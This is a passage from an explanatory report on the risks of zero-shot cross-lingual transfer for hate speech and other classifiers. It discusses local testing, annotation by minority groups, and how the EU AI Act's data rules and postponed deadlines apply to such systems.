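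It takes little extra work to consider cultural as well as linguistic distance when choosing source languages, since survey scores are free and the datasets already exist. In *Cultural Compass*, survey scores were a better guide than grammar for offensive language, but not by enough to replace a local test. A developer could use both kinds of distance to shortlist sources, then compare them on locally labelled data.

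Counterfactual tests can find biases that a random sample of posts would miss, if local people choose the groups. A test that swaps African American and European American names is of little use in Kenya, where the relevant names may be Kikuyu and Luo. A few native speakers can write templates that produce thousands of sentence pairs. For hate speech, they also have to state the correct label for each sentence, because changing the group may rightly change the label. Multilingual HateCheck, the separate test that exposed the problem with the Arabic posts, works this way. It has about 3,000 cases in each of ten languages, including harmless sentences that resemble hate speech.

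Of these measures, local review and appeal cost the most, because the organisation has to pay people for as long as the system runs. They are also the only ones that can correct a decision about a particular person. An appeal is useful only if the affected person learns of the decision, can object in their own language and reaches someone who knows the local context. There is little evidence on how much local review and appeal reduce errors, and Meta's dialect routing has not added to it.

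### When the alternative is no system at all

The strongest objection to avoiding zero-shot transfer is that speakers of many languages would have no protection from hate speech, because few languages have any labelled data. Detection of explicit threats and slurs transfers well between most language pairs tested, so an English-trained filter would probably catch some of the worst abuse. Rejecting the filter because it misjudges subtler remarks would keep it from violating a community's norms, but would also leave members of that community exposed to death threats.

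This is a good argument for using transfer to find explicit threats, but not for automatically removing everything the model flags as offensive. In the earlier *HateDay* illustration, nearly four in five flagged posts were harmless, so removing them all would silence more people than it protected. A moderator could read the flagged posts instead, and the moderator's decisions would provide the local labels the language lacks.

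Companies can also usually collect some local labels instead of relying on zero-shot transfer. Adding just 20 to English data gave usable results in some languages, and a company with the budget to run a filter in Quechua can pay for ten hours of labelling. If it cannot find anyone who speaks the language, it also has no one to hear appeals, and automatic decisions would be hardest to defend in that case.

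For benefits, jobs and school places, the alternative to a model is usually the person who already decides. That person may be slow or prejudiced, so a model could still be an improvement, but the developer has to show this by comparing the two on local cases.

A developer who starts with zero-shot transfer can limit the harm by using it only for explicit threats, having people confirm removals, and setting a date by which local labels must replace it. Without a date, a temporary filter could easily become permanent because the language would already look covered.

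### When local norms are unfair to minorities

Local labels may reflect local prejudice as well as the local meaning of an insult. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, and they note that the United Arab Emirates does not treat sexual orientation as a protected characteristic. Annotators who followed that rule would not label abuse of gay people as hate speech. The higher stigma around mental illness that Xu and Hu found in Chinese raises the same problem. If the models have learned real local attitudes, matching those attitudes more closely could discourage people from seeking help.

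Majority voting makes this worse. Suppose 10% of annotators belong to a minority, and five randomly chosen annotators label each post. Minority annotators will outnumber the others on fewer than 1 post in 100, so their view of an insult aimed at them will almost never decide the label. Recruiting more annotators in the same proportions would not help. A developer can instead recruit extra annotators from the groups that a post targets, report their labels separately, and have someone examine the posts where those labels differ from the majority's.

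It also helps to separate what words mean from what a platform or service should allow. Local annotators can best judge whether a phrase is an insult, a joke or an exclamation of annoyance. Whether people may insult a minority is a policy question, and a majority vote among annotators is a poor way to settle it. A platform might use labels from Emirati annotators to learn which Arabic words demean gay people, and rely on its own rules to protect gay people.

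This does reintroduce an outside norm, sometimes for good reason. But unlike in zero-shot transfer, someone has chosen the norm openly and can defend or change it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the European Union's AI Act will require training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to take account of the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where each system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must check the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them, so data that reflect a local prejudice would not be enough.

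These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices

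Annex III has eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, migration and asylum, and the administration of justice, according to the *High-risk AI systems* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. The Commission's guidance on *Education and vocational training* covers systems that decide on admission, and its guidance on *Essential Services* covers systems that decide eligibility for public benefits. Content moderation is not among the eight areas, so removing posts does not by itself make a hate speech filter high-risk.

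Whether a mental-health screening system counts as high-risk can depend on how it is used. Under European Commission guidance, a system is high-risk if it decides who is eligible for a preventive health screening. A system that only identifies people who may need care falls outside that category, provided that nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. A screening tool that counts as a medical device may come under the product rules instead.

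Article 10 doesn't mention language or ban zero-shot transfer outright, but a developer who relies on transfer will probably find it harder to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, the Act presumes a system meets the rule on setting if its developer trained and tested it on data from the setting of use. A zero-shot classifier has no labelled training data from the target community, so its developer would probably need other evidence, such as results on a local test set. Official technical standards could clarify what evidence is enough, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

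The amendment also makes it easier to look for gaps between groups, which can require sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, developers and users of any AI system may now process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. The new provision covers moderation systems but doesn't require these checks, and data protection law still applies.

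Older systems may be exempt from the data rule. Under the transitional provisions, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, the rules generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they take effect. The Act is stricter about systems intended for public authorities. But a company that starts selling an English-trained system for scoring job applications before December 2027, and doesn't significantly change its design, might never have to show that it works for applicants who write in Maltese.
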